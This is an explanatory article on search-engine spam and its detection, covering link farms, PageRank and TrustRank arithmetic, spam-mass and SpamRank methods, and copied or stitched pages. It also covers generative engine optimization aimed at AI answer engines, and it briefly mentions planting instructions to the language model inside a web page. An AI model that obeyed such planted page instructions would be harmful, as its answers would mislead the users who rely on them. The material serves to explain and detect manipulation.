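# Search-engine spam from link farms to pages written for AI answers, and which detection methods still work

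## How search engines and AI answer engines choose pages

Web spam is content or links made mainly to win a better place in search results or AI answers than their value to readers earns. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* dates the concept to 1996, and spammers have changed their methods each time search engines changed how they rank pages. In the 1990s, spammers filled pages with repeated keywords. Once search engines started to count links, spammers built link farms, groups of pages that exist to link to a target page and raise its score. Some spammers now write for AI answer engines, such as ChatGPT's web search or Google's AI Overviews, which retrieve web pages for a question and use a language model to write one answer from them, usually with citations.

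The line between honest promotion and spam is hard to draw. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) counts as spam any deliberate action "meant to trigger an unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance" for a page, given the page's true value. That definition covers anything that raises a page's rank without improving the page, including much of what consultants sell as "ethical" optimization. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) quotes an older test, under which anything a site owner would still do if search engines did not exist is not spam. Both tests depend on a motive or on a page's worth, and software cannot measure either, so detectors look for the traces that spamming tends to leave. Useful sites can also spam. In 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de from its index for spamming, though the site was useful to people looking for a BMW.

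Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers as well as search rankings. Google made this explicit on May 15, 2026, and PPC Land (2026), an online advertising trade news site, noted that the update added no new rules.

Spam is profitable because searchers mostly look at the top results and because pages are cheap to make. Spirin and Han cite studies in which searchers requested only the first page of results for 85% of queries and clicked only the first three to five links. Castillo and Davison cite an estimate that in 2005 a spammer could earn a few dollars per sale through Amazon or eBay, about $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 per new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors buy anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to make a profit. But extra pages cost little or nothing to make, and no central authority vouches for whoever publishes them, as Computing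 Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* points out. Estimates of how much of the web was spam in those years range from 6% to 22%, partly because some researchers counted pages and others counted whole hosts.

### Matching words

Early search engines ranked pages mostly by comparing their words with the words of the query. The standard measure was TF-IDF, which multiplies two numbers for each word that the query and the page share and adds up the products:

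score(page, query) = sum over shared words of TF(word) × IDF(word)

TF, the term frequency, is the share of a page's words that are a given word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher when fewer pages in the collection use the word. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. It appears on 4 of the 40 pages in the collection, so its IDF in their simple version is 40/4 = 10. The page's score for the query "apple" is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

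If the page's owner types "apple" ten more times at the bottom, the word makes up 16 of 40 words, TF rises to 0.4, and the score doubles to 4, though readers learn nothing new. The owner has little control over how many other pages use the word, so repeating it is the obvious trick. A spammer who wants to appear in results for many queries instead adds a whole dictionary to the page, which works best for rare words that few legitimate pages contain.

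Word matching gave poor results even without spam. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page (1998) observed that word matching favours very short pages made up of the query and a few other words. One major engine answered "Bill Clinton" with a page that consisted of a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own search page among the top ten results for its own name. Brin and Page also wrote that site owners abused any text visitors could not see, such as the keyword lists in a page's header. Word matching can be manipulated because it relies on text written by the people who want their pages to rank.

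### Links as votes

Brin and Page wanted evidence that came from somebody else. When the author of one page links to another, they treated the link as a kind of citation, or a vote. Their score, PageRank, weighs each vote by the score of the page that casts it, and splits that weight among all the links on the page. For a page A that receives links from pages T1 to Tn:

PR(A) = (1 − c)/N + c × [PR(T1)/L(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/L(Tn)]

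Here N is the number of pages on the web, L(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. (Brin and Page printed the formula without dividing by N. Their scores therefore average one, although their text has them adding up to one. Dividing by N fixes this, as long as every page links somewhere, and leaves the order of pages unchanged.)

Brin and Page explained PageRank with a "random surfer" who, at each step, either follows a random link on the current page, with probability 0.85, or gets bored and jumps to a random page, with probability 0.15. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer on that page.

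The definition looks circular, since each score depends on other scores, but repeated calculation settles it. Take a web of three pages. X links to Y and Z, Y links to Z, and Z links to X. With N = 3 and c = 0.85, every page gets 0.15/3 = 0.05 from the random jumps, so:

- PR(X) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(Z)
- PR(Y) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(X)/2
- PR(Z) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(X)/2 + PR(Y)]

Each page starts with a score of one third, and each round puts the previous scores into the right-hand sides of the equations to get the new ones. In the first round, Y gets 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.333/2 = 0.192, while Z, with two incoming links, gets 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475.

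| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.199 | 0.406 |
| 8 | 0.387 | 0.217 | 0.396 |
| 13 | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

The scores rise and fall by less and less, and their first three decimals stop changing after round 13. X and Y have one incoming link each, but X ends with nearly twice Y's score because its link comes from Z, the highest-scoring page, which links to no other page.

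Stuffing a page with words does not change its PageRank, but spammers can exploit the 0.05 that every page receives no matter who links to it. A spammer who creates pages in bulk can link them all to one target and pool those amounts there. Brin and Page suggested letting the bored surfer jump only to one chosen page or group of pages, which could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages using plain PageRank, without that restriction, and 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation.

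Search engines combine a page's relevance to the query and its importance across the web into one ranking. They keep the formula secret, and Castillo and Davison argue that a spammer's best strategy is therefore to manipulate any signal the engine might be using.

### From a question to an AI answer

An AI answer engine builds on a search engine. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer engine as a chain of three components: a retriever finds candidate pages, a reranker reorders them and picks the few that the language model will read, and a generator writes the answer with citations. Commercial engines usually rewrite the user's question before retrieving pages.

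Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, watched the process from outside. Between March and July 2026 they put up to 80 questions to four versions of ChatGPT, repeated most of them 20 times, and read the data that ChatGPT's servers sent back to the browser. These are averages per answer:

| ChatGPT setting | Searches | Candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
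| 5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| 5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The question sets differed in size, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the last column includes supporting pages that ChatGPT attached to a cited page. Still, the number of candidate pages varies about fourfold, while the number of cited pages hardly changes.

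The first step is to rewrite the user's question as search queries. Jiang and colleagues never saw the 5.3 or 5.5 version search for a question exactly as the user had typed it. In about two thirds of the runs on Chinese questions, these versions searched only in English, so a page planted in English can reach someone who asked in Chinese. Google's engine sends out several related searches at once. Google's guide for site owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Manipulators have no access to the rewriting, but they can guess the resulting searches and publish a page for each. Google treats this as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate its rankings or AI answers.

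The older tricks still apply at the next step, retrieval. Google retrieves pages for its AI answers with its ordinary ranking systems, so words and links count as they did before. Kim and colleagues built a test engine that used BM25, a refined relative of TF-IDF, to search 171,003 web pages. In their experiments, titles, headings and similar structural fields did most to get a page retrieved. Rewriting the body text to influence the language model often removed the page from the results before it reached the model. A manipulator can also benefit from another site's standing by publishing on one that already ranks well. Google's policies restrict this, though they exempt sites built for user-generated content, such as forums.

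Reranking is the final selection step. Bratseth, writing on the blog of the search-software maker Vespa, quotes the answer engine Perplexity on its own system, in which fast scorers thin out the candidates and slower "cross-encoder" models pick the last few. A cross-encoder takes the question and a passage together and outputs a relevance score for the pair. Kim and colleagues' reranker scored single passages this way, and informative body text helped there. A manipulator can influence how closely one passage fits the question, even if the rest of the page is poor.

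The model then writes the answer and attaches the citations, and the wording of a page directly affects what it writes. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) supports an earlier finding that language models are most influenced by text that closely matches the user's query. If people ask for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a shop whose page makes exactly that claim is likely to be recommended, even if the claim is false. A cruder method is to put instructions to the model in the page.

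Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the craft of getting AI answer engines to cite or repeat one's content. Its best-known figure is a gain of "up to 40%", which Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, traces to an experiment in which adding quotations to a page raised its position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. The researchers gave the model five pages, including the altered one, so the experiment tested the effect of wording after retrieval, not whether an engine would have found the page. Martinez also notes that honest rewriting and manipulation both work by changing the text that the model reads. He would distinguish them by truthfulness, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions.

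Chance plays a part at every step. When Jiang and colleagues asked the same question 20 times, more than 40% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run. The websites varied less from run to run than the individual pages did, and candidates that came up more often were more likely to be cited. This is a correlation, but it would give manipulators a reason to spread a message over many pages.

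### A list or a single text

A search engine lists pages for the reader to judge, while an answer engine reads a few pages itself and returns one text. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a search for "Kaiser pharmacy" whose second result was a spam page on techdictionary.com. Anyone looking for a pharmacy could see from the address that a dictionary site was the wrong place and click the next link. If a language model had used a sentence from that page, it would have read like the rest of the answer, and the address would have appeared only in a citation, if at all.

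Few people check those citations. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of such visits, against 16% when the page had only ordinary results. People may ask different questions when a summary appears, so this comparison alone doesn't show that summaries caused the difference. In an early 2026 experiment described in ProMarket, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen gave over 1,000 people a browser extension that, at random, either left Google unchanged or removed its AI Overviews. Where an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, PPC Land reported. Readers who don't click may not believe the summary, but they lose the chance to notice anything wrong with the page behind it.

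Google defends its AI Overviews by saying that they rely on its core ranking systems and show information that top web results support. This protects readers to the extent that those systems keep spam out of the top results.

### Scoring a spam detector

A spam detector's precision is the share of flagged pages that are spam, and its recall is the share of all spam pages that it flags. A false positive is an honest page that it flags as spam.

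Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are spam, and a detector flags 86 of them along with 20 of the 900 honest pages, which are false positives. Its recall is 86/100, or 86%, and its precision is 86/106, or 81%. Spirin and Han report similar rates for an early classifier, which caught 86.2% of spam and correctly passed 97.8% of honest pages.

If the same detector runs on 1,000 pages of which only 10 are spam, it catches about 9 of them and wrongly flags about 22 of the 990 legitimate ones, so its precision drops to 29%. The detector is no worse, but most of the pages it flags are now legitimate. Any precision figure should therefore be reported with the share of spam in the test collection.

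Whether it is worse to flag an honest page or miss a spam page depends on what the engine does with flagged pages. If a search engine removes an honest page, the site loses visitors, so false positives are harmful. An answer engine that needs six pages out of twenty can skip a doubtful one and use another, but a single missed spam page may supply the main claim of the answer. Skipping doubtful pages works less well for obscure questions, where there may be no other page to use and where spammers can most easily get their pages chosen.

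## Link farms and the methods that found them

Researchers call the pages in a link farm that link to the target "boosting pages." Castillo and Davison repeat advice to site owners that a search consultant who proposes hardly any changes to the site's own pages is probably going to build a link farm.

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out how much PageRank a farm can gain and which links it needs. Its formulas are easier to read if every score is multiplied by N, the number of pages on the web, so that the average page scores 1 and the random jumps give each page 0.15.

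### What a farm earns

Take a target with k boosting pages. Each boosting page has a single link, to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Nobody else links to the farm. If t is the target's score and b is the score of each boosting page, PageRank gives:

- b = (1 − c) + c × t/k
- t = (1 − c) + c × k × b

Putting the expression for b into the equation for t leaves:

t = (1 − c) + ck(1 − c) + c²t

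Moving c²t to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), gives:

t = (ck + 1)/(1 + c)

With c = 0.85 and 1,000 boosting pages, the target scores 851/1.85 = 460. A page without a farm would need about 5,400 links from average pages with ten outgoing links each to match that. The boosting pages score 0.54 each, so the farm's total score is 1,001, the same as that of 1,001 average pages. The farm gets this total just for having 1,001 pages, and its links concentrate almost half of it on the target. Each further boosting page adds 0.46 to the target's score.

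The target raises its own score by linking back to the boosting pages. If it had no links, or linked only to other people's sites, it would score just 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15 = 128. A random surfer on the target follows a link with probability 0.85 and, if that link leads to a boosting page, returns with probability 0.85. So 72% of the target's score comes back after two steps, 72% of that comes back after two more, and so on, which multiplies the score by 1/(1 − 0.7225), or 3.6.

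Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages does better. To do equally well, the boosting pages must link only to the target, and the target must link to one or more boosting pages and nothing else. Linking to all of them has a practical advantage, because a crawler that finds the target then finds the whole farm.

Spammers can also get links on pages they don't own, for instance on an unmoderated bulletin board. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these hijacked links, and show that all of them should point at the target too. Each link carries its page's score divided by the number of links on that page. If the scores carried by all the hijacked links add up to λ, the target gains cλ/(1 − c²), or 3.06λ. One link on a page that scores 100 and has ten links raises the target's score as much as 67 boosting pages. The spammer can't control what other people's pages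 score, but can add as many boosting pages as the budget for domains and hosting allows.

### Farms that cooperate

Two spammers can do better together than apart, provided they connect their farms in the right way. If all the boosting pages link to both targets, each target ends up with the average of the two original scores. The owner of the smaller farm gains what the owner of the larger one loses. If the targets instead link to each other and drop their links to the boosting pages, both gain:

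| Arrangement, with 1,000 boosting pages per target | Target | Each boosting page |
|---|---|---|
| One farm, target does not link back | 128 | 0.15 |
| One farm, target links back | 460 | 0.54 |
| Two farms, targets link only to each other | 851 | 0.15 |

In a single farm, the random surfer leaves the target page for a boosting page at every other step, and the score on a boosting page doesn't help the spammer. If two target pages link to each other, the surfer stays on pages the spammers want to rank.

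Larger alliances bring disagreements among farm owners. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages each. By their formulas, if every target links to every other target, the PageRank score of the smallest farm's target rises from 460 to about 4,150, and that of the largest farm's target rises from about 4,600 to 5,200. If the targets form a ring, each linking to the next, the score of the largest farm's target drops to about 4,320, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying. Existing members benefit from admitting a new farm only if it has at least about as many boosting pages as they have on average.

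Some practitioners thought this was out of date. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a search marketer who had read only the introduction objected that good link spammers no longer link their pages to each other and just get links from as many pages as possible. In the formulas, such a spammer has few boosting pages and a large λ, and most of the detectors below are weakest in that case.

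The ideal farm is also easy to recognise. Machine-built farms often contain thousands of pages with exactly the same number of links, far more than one would expect on the ordinary web, and a 2004 analysis found that the vast majority of such outliers were spam. Spammers can avoid this pattern by making their farms irregular, which lowers their score slightly. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that an irregular farm is equivalent to a regular one with somewhat fewer boosting pages.

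### TrustRank

The farm's whole score comes from the 0.15 that PageRank gives every page. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, introduced, gives it only to pages that a person has checked. Brin and Page had suggested restricting the jumps in this way, and TrustRank adds a procedure for choosing the pages. The bored surfer now jumps only to this seed set:

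TR(A) = (1 − c) × d(A) + c × [TR(T1)/L(T1) + … + TR(Tn)/L(Tn)]

Here d(A) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if A is a seed, and 0 otherwise. Trust spreads from the seeds along links and weakens at each step, because each page splits its trust among its links and 15% is lost. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify the splitting by arguing that people choose links more carefully when a page has only a few.

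In the farm above, the boosting pages now receive trust only from the target, and the target receives it only from them, so every page scores zero regardless of how many there are. If outside links bring in trust of λ, the target scores 3.06λ, compared with 0.85λ without the farm. The farm raises the score by keeping trust circulating, but one boosting page does this as well as a thousand.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the complete August 2003 index of the AltaVista search engine, several billion pages that they grouped into 31 million sites. They wanted seeds from which trust would reach many other sites, so they ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites that link widely. The top of the list was full of spam, including sites where spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites. The researchers therefore kept only those of the top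 25,000 sites that appeared in a major web directory, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and accepted the 178 that were free of spam and had a clearly identifiable institution or company behind them.

For the test, they sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 buckets that each held 5% of the total score. The top bucket had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each bucket, and 748 of the 1,000 were usable, of which 613 were honest and 135 were spam. After watching search engine staff at work, one of the authors judged all the sites alone, so the labels may be biased.

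Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second PageRank bucket were spam, while the top five TrustRank buckets, which were the same sizes as the PageRank buckets, contained virtually none. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank bucket down by seven buckets on average. It helped much less further down the list. Across its top ten buckets, 86% of the sampled sites were honest, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and these buckets contained only 55% of the honest sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero whether they were honest or not. TrustRank can keep spam off the top of a ranking, but a low score is weak evidence that a site is spam.

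*Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 paper, criticises TrustRank because the seed set may not represent all the topics on the web, and because TrustRank favours larger communities. An honest site in a field that no seed links to gets little trust.

The obvious way around TrustRank is to get a link from a trusted page. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who post links on message boards, and others who build a "honey pot" (a useful page, such as a copy of Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam pages). In their example web of seven pages, a spam page with one link from a good seed scores 0.13, while one honest page scores 0.12 and another, with no incoming links, scores 0.

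On the real web, such a link could raise the target's score a great deal. If the scores of all 31 million sites add up to 31 million, the jumps alone give each of the 178 seeds about 26,000. If a seed site has 50 links and one leads to the farm, the target scores about 1,600, more than three times what it got from 1,000 boosting pages under PageRank.

### Spam mass

A page can have low trust because it is spam or because hardly anyone links to it. Spam mass separates these cases by comparing trust with ordinary PageRank. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and two colleagues computed two scores for each page: its PageRank p, and a second score p′ from a run in which the random jumps go only to known good pages. The relative spam mass is the share of the score that disappears:

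mass = (p − p′)/p

For the farm with no outside links, p is 460 and p′ is 0, so the mass is 1. A page that gets its score from good pages has a mass near 0. Pages with a low p are unimportant, so nobody needs to investigate them.

On the same AltaVista index, the method picked out 25,000 of the 31 million sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of those 25,000 were targets of very large link farms, a high precision given that most sites in the index are legitimate. But the method is designed to find the largest farms, and the figure doesn't show how many smaller ones it missed.

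Hijacked links can hide a farm from this method. If the owner of the same farm also collects links worth λ = 1,000 on pages that count as good, those links add 3,063 to the target's score. The farm's 460 is then only 13% of the total, and the target looks mostly honest. The method can also mistake honest sites for spam. If the list of good pages misses part of the web, honest sites there can have high PageRank but little trust, as spam does.

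### SpamRank

Checking pages by hand is slow, so András Benczúr and three colleagues at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences tried to detect spam without it. Their method, SpamRank, which they presented at the *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (AIRWeb) in 2005, examines where a page's PageRank score comes from. Across the web as a whole, PageRank follows a power law, with very many low-scoring pages, very few high-scoring ones, and a smooth decline in between. The pages that contribute to a legitimate page's score should show the same pattern on a smaller scale, because their owners decided to link independently of each other.

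SpamRank has three steps. First, it starts 1,000 random walks from every page and records where they end. If walks from page A often end on page B, A is a supporter of B. Second, for each page with at least 1,000 supporters, it sorts the supporters into buckets by PageRank and checks how close the logarithms of the bucket counts come to a straight line, as a power law would require. It measures the fit as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect line, and if the result is below 0.85, it gives all the supporters a penalty that grows with the shortfall. Third, it runs PageRank again with the random jumps going only to penalised pages, in proportion to their penalties, so the pages they boost get high spam scores.

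In the farm above, all 1,000 boosting pages score 0.54 and fall into one bucket. The patterns that Benczúr and colleagues found suspicious include supporters with nearly equal scores, like these, and a page that gets its score only from a very large number of very low-ranked pages.

They tested the method on 31.2 million pages from German sites, crawled in April 2004, with 962 million links. They sampled 1,000 pages, again weighted towards high PageRank, and 910 were usable. In this sample, the top four SpamRank buckets contained a large amount of spam. Because the sample favoured pages with high PageRank, they also drew 100 new pages from the top five SpamRank buckets, and more than half of these weren't spam. Most of the wrongly suspected pages came from forums, online shops and document archives, where software generates dense, regular links between a site's pages.

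Benczúr and colleagues think it fair to mark such pages, since their internal links inflate their PageRank just as a farm's do. That is a reasonable argument for discounting those links, but as a spam filter, SpamRank would have flagged more honest pages than spam in the group it rated most suspicious. The human judges also had trouble, and pairs who rated the same 100 pages had an agreement score of only 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about pages in affiliate programmes, which pay sites for sending customers to a shop, and about certain groups of pages that linked to each other.

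A spammer who knows the test can pass it by giving the boosting pages a natural spread of scores. Benczúr and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that no method based only on links could tell a complete copy of the web from the original. They assume spammers can't afford to copy the unimportant parts.

### Spreading distrust backwards

TrustRank follows links forward from good pages. Other methods start from known spam and follow links backwards, on the assumption that a page that links to spam is probably spam itself. Folklore among search marketers attributed one such method, BadRank, to Google. Anti-Trust Rank, by Krishnan and Raj of Stanford, is another version, listed in the programme of AIRWeb 2006. It uses TrustRank's calculation with spam pages as seeds and every link reversed.

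This works well on the farm, where labelling one page exposes all 1,001. Once a reviewer has labelled the target as spam, distrust flows to the boosting pages, because all their links lead to the target, and from them back to the target. If no outside page links to the farm, all of the distrust stays inside it, with 54% on the target and the rest spread over the boosting pages. But an honest message board also receives distrust if a spammer has posted a link to the target there, and a new farm that doesn't link to any known spam receives none.

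The best evidence on how often honest pages link to spam comes from South Korea. Whang, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Anti-TrustRank with Qualified Site-level Seeds for Link-based Web Spam Detection*, took two samples of the web from Naver, the country's most popular search engine. Ten experts spent about three months labelling them. One sample has 856,404 pages, of which 47,301 are spam, and just under 4 million links. To see what chance would produce, Whang and colleagues shuffled the labels 30 times and counted the links again:

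| Links in the first sample | Actual | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal page to spam page | 2,157 | 208,725 |
| Spam page to spam page | 214,311 | 12,375 |
| Normal site to spam site | 17,551 | 11,771 |
| Spam site to spam site | 4,759 | 2,321 |

About one in 1,700 links on normal pages led to a spam page. But when links are counted between whole sites, almost a quarter of those from normal sites went to spam sites, more than chance would produce. Spammers had posted pages on normal sites, or hacked the sites to add pages, and these pages linked to spam elsewhere. A detector that treats a site as a single unit, as the TrustRank experiment did, would therefore pass trust from those sites to spam, while one that works backwards from spam would count those links against the sites.

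Whang and colleagues had experts judge whole sites and then look for spam pages inside the normal ones, because labelling pages one at a time would take too long. They trained a classifier to choose which sites the experts should look at first, and they spread distrust from page to page, starting with the spam the experts found. This detected more spam pages than any other way of choosing the starting pages that they tried.

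### Searching for dense groups

Link structure can also reveal a farm without any labels. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues, in *Link-Based Spam Detection*, cite a 2005 method by Gibson and colleagues that finds simple farms by looking for groups of pages that share their outgoing links. The farm's 1,000 boosting pages all have the same outgoing links, but a single shared link is weak evidence, since many honest pages might link only to the same popular site. The pattern is much clearer when a spammer uses the same boosting pages for several targets.

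Wu and Davison, whose work Benczúr and colleagues summarise, used another overlap. In a farm, the pages that link to a page tend to be the same pages it links to. For the target above, the two groups are identical. Wu and Davison took pages with a large overlap as seeds, added pages that linked to many of the bad pages already found, and then deleted the links between bad pages. After that, even a simple weighted count of links gave clearly better top-ten results than an established link-ranking method. Their method combines a search for dense groups with the spreading of distrust, and needs no human reviewer to choose the seeds.

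A third test, from Zhang and colleagues, measures how strongly a group of pages amplifies the PageRank it receives, by dividing the group's total PageRank by the amount that comes from pages outside the group. In the alliance of two farms, the two targets together score 1,702 and receive 255 from their boosting pages, a ratio of 6.7, which equals 1/(1 − c). Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina treat ratios close to this value as a sign of collusion. They note that bloggers who often refer to each other can produce the same ratio, so a high ratio is only a reason to look closer. They suggest first using spam mass to find part of a farm, then using this ratio to find the pages colluding with it.

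Researchers later combined many such clues. *Web Spam Detection*, a summary of one group's research, describes counting a page's supporters by how many links away they are. The farm's target has 1,000 supporters one link away and no new ones further out, while a page that people link to for its own sake would normally have more at each step. The group combined several such measures with features such as PageRank and TrustRank in a classifier. The classifier did not use a page's text, but its precision equalled that of the best classifiers that did.

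### What the detectors take for granted

All of these methods assume that good pages rarely link to bad ones. If good pages often linked to bad ones, trust would spread to farms and distrust to honest sites. SpamRank and the searches for dense groups don't use seeds, but they would fail too, because a spam target with many honest supporters looks like any other popular page. The Naver counts support the assumption for pages but contradict it for sites.

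The assumption also fails when honest people help. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers and other page authors around the world agreed to link the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's home page, and several search engines returned it as the first result for that phrase. The links came from real people's pages, so there was no link farm to detect. Spammers can get a similar effect by paying for links.

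The other assumption is that links take money or effort to get. The owner of a farm pays for domains and hosting, and gains 0.46 for each extra page. A link from a trusted site used to require persuading somebody that the page deserved it. Comment sections let spammers get such links with almost no effort. At the same workshop where Benczúr and colleagues presented SpamRank, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel described how a simple program could visit random blogs and leave comments with links to the spammer's page. Many blogs scored well because they linked to each other so densely, and the comment links passed some of that score to the spammer's page. Mishne and colleagues considered link farms fairly easy to identify from their structure and comment spam much harder to track down.

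Early in 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed with makers of blogging software on a tag, "nofollow", that marks a link as untrusted so that it passes on no score. The tag helped only where site owners used it, and Yahoo's search blog, which had announced it, hadn't yet adopted it when Mishne and colleagues wrote. Fifteen years later, in the Naver sample, nearly 98% of the links between spam pages on different sites came from spam pages on normal sites.

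## Keyword-stuffed and machine-stitched pages

Spammers need text to fill the pages of a link farm. Repeating a search term or pasting in a dictionary takes little effort, but anyone who reads a line or two can tell that something is wrong. By the early 2000s spammers had programs that produced more convincing pages. Castillo and Davison list "weaving", which inserts spam phrases into text copied from another site, and "stitching", which joins copied passages into a new page.

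Researchers at Microsoft found a large stitching operation by accident while measuring how fast the web changes. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes how they downloaded 151 million pages once a week for 11 weeks. German pages changed completely from one week to the next at about nine times the rate for the whole web, because a single operator accounted for over 1 million of the roughly 6 million German addresses in the crawl. The operator's pages were spread across 116,654 host names (the part of a web address that identifies the site), all of which led to one IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet). Whichever page a visitor asked for, the software put together a new one from random German sentences.

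Each sentence was grammatical, so searchers couldn't tell from the short extract under a search result that the page was spam. The many host names made links between the operator's own pages look like links from independent sites. A crawler, the program that downloads pages for a search engine, usually limits its requests to any one host as a courtesy, so using 116,654 hosts also allowed far more requests.

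Other spammers generated pages from templates. In the set that Fetterly and colleagues examined, some text appeared on every page, some was optional, and a program filled the remaining slots with two- to four-word phrases from a small dictionary.

### Looking for outliers

In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork argued that machine-made pages differ from the rest of the web in ways that simple counting can reveal. The method is to measure one property of every page or site, plot how the values spread, and inspect the extremes. It needs no labelled examples and hardly any knowledge of the language. The three researchers also applied for a patent, and the application, *Content evaluation* (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), explains several of the properties:

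- Length of the host name. Programs that invent host names tend to use more dots, dashes and digits than people do. Spirin and Han report that 80 of the 100 longest host names in the study referred to adult sites and 11 to financial credit.
- Host names per machine. Thousands or millions of names on one IP address suggest that a program made them up.
- Host-machine ratio. This divides the number of host names a page links to by the number of machines behind them. A page that seems to recommend 60 sites, all of them on 3 machines, has a ratio of 20.
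- Variation in word count. Pages from one template all come out at about the same length.
- Weekly change. Spirin and Han give a figure of 97.2% for how reliably this property alone identified the most volatile spam hosts.

Some legitimate sites are outliers too. The patent application mentions online communities and collections of personal pages, which may put a great many host names on one IP address. A spammer who knows which properties the engine measures can also bring a site back into the normal range, sometimes with very little work. Fetterly and colleagues admit they would have missed the German operator if the software had always returned the same page for the same address, for instance by using the address to seed its random-number generator. The pages would then have stayed the same from week to week, and most of their other statistics would not have flagged the site, so they needed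 a test that looked at the copied text itself.

### Comparing short runs of words

The usual way to find near-duplicates, pages whose text is almost the same, is to break each page into short overlapping runs of words and count how many runs two pages share. Take two hotel pages:

- Our hotel in Lisbon offers free parking and a large pool
- Our hotel in Madrid offers free parking and a large pool

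Each sentence has nine runs of three consecutive words. In the first sentence, these are "our hotel in", "hotel in Lisbon", "in Lisbon offers", and so on. The two sentences share six runs and together contain 9 + 9 − 6 = 12 different ones, so their overlap is 6/12, or 50%. Statisticians call this share the Jaccard coefficient.

Changing one word lowers the overlap between two versions of a page less when the page is longer. Fetterly and colleagues compared runs of five words and treated each page as a circle, with the last word followed by the first, so a 300-word page has 300 runs. Changing one word alters five runs, and if no run repeats, the two versions share 295 of 305 different runs, an overlap of 96.7%. Changing ten words at least five words apart alters 50 runs and lowers the overlap to 250/350, or 71%.

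The researchers' collections held about 100 billion five-word runs, so they compared samples. A mathematical function turns each run on a page into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the run with the smallest number. Repeating this with 84 different functions gives 84 sampled runs per page. For each function, two pages yield the same run only if the smallest number across both pages belongs to a run they share, so the chance of a match equals the overlap. The researchers split the 84 runs into six groups of 14 and counted two pages as near-duplicates if at least two groups matched completely. By that rule, the page with one changed word has about a 97% chance of matching the original, and the page with ten changed words has about a 0.1% chance.

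The test therefore catches pages copied whole. About a third of all web pages were near-duplicates of pages in the other two thirds. But it misses pages made from a template with ten well-spaced slots in every 300 words, and it misses stitched pages because they share little text with any single other page.

Fetterly and colleagues therefore set the near-duplicates aside and searched the remaining pages for runs that many of them shared. They called a run popular if it turned up in the samples of at least five pages. On the German operator's site, the vast majority of pages had 50 to 80 popular runs among their 84 sampled runs. They then looked for each page's "covering set", a group of other pages that together contain all its popular runs, by repeatedly adding the page that supplied the most missing ones. Almost all the pieces of the German pages came from other people's servers.

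Some sites reuse text legitimately. Fetterly and colleagues examined the 15 largest sites whose pages consistently had many popular runs. The German operator came first. Three others were pornographic, one was satellite TV spam that recombined its own text, and one had copied more than half of each page from the Open Directory. The other nine were a weather site, whose forecasts combined a few stock terms, and sites such as about.com and citysearch.com that generate pages from a database. Even with near-duplicates excluded, at least half the sampled runs were popular on 44% of pages in the 2002 crawl and 29% in a 2004 crawl. Many of the most popular runs were number sequences, copyright notices and the menus of forum software. Fetterly and colleagues concede that the covering-set technique does not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate reuse.

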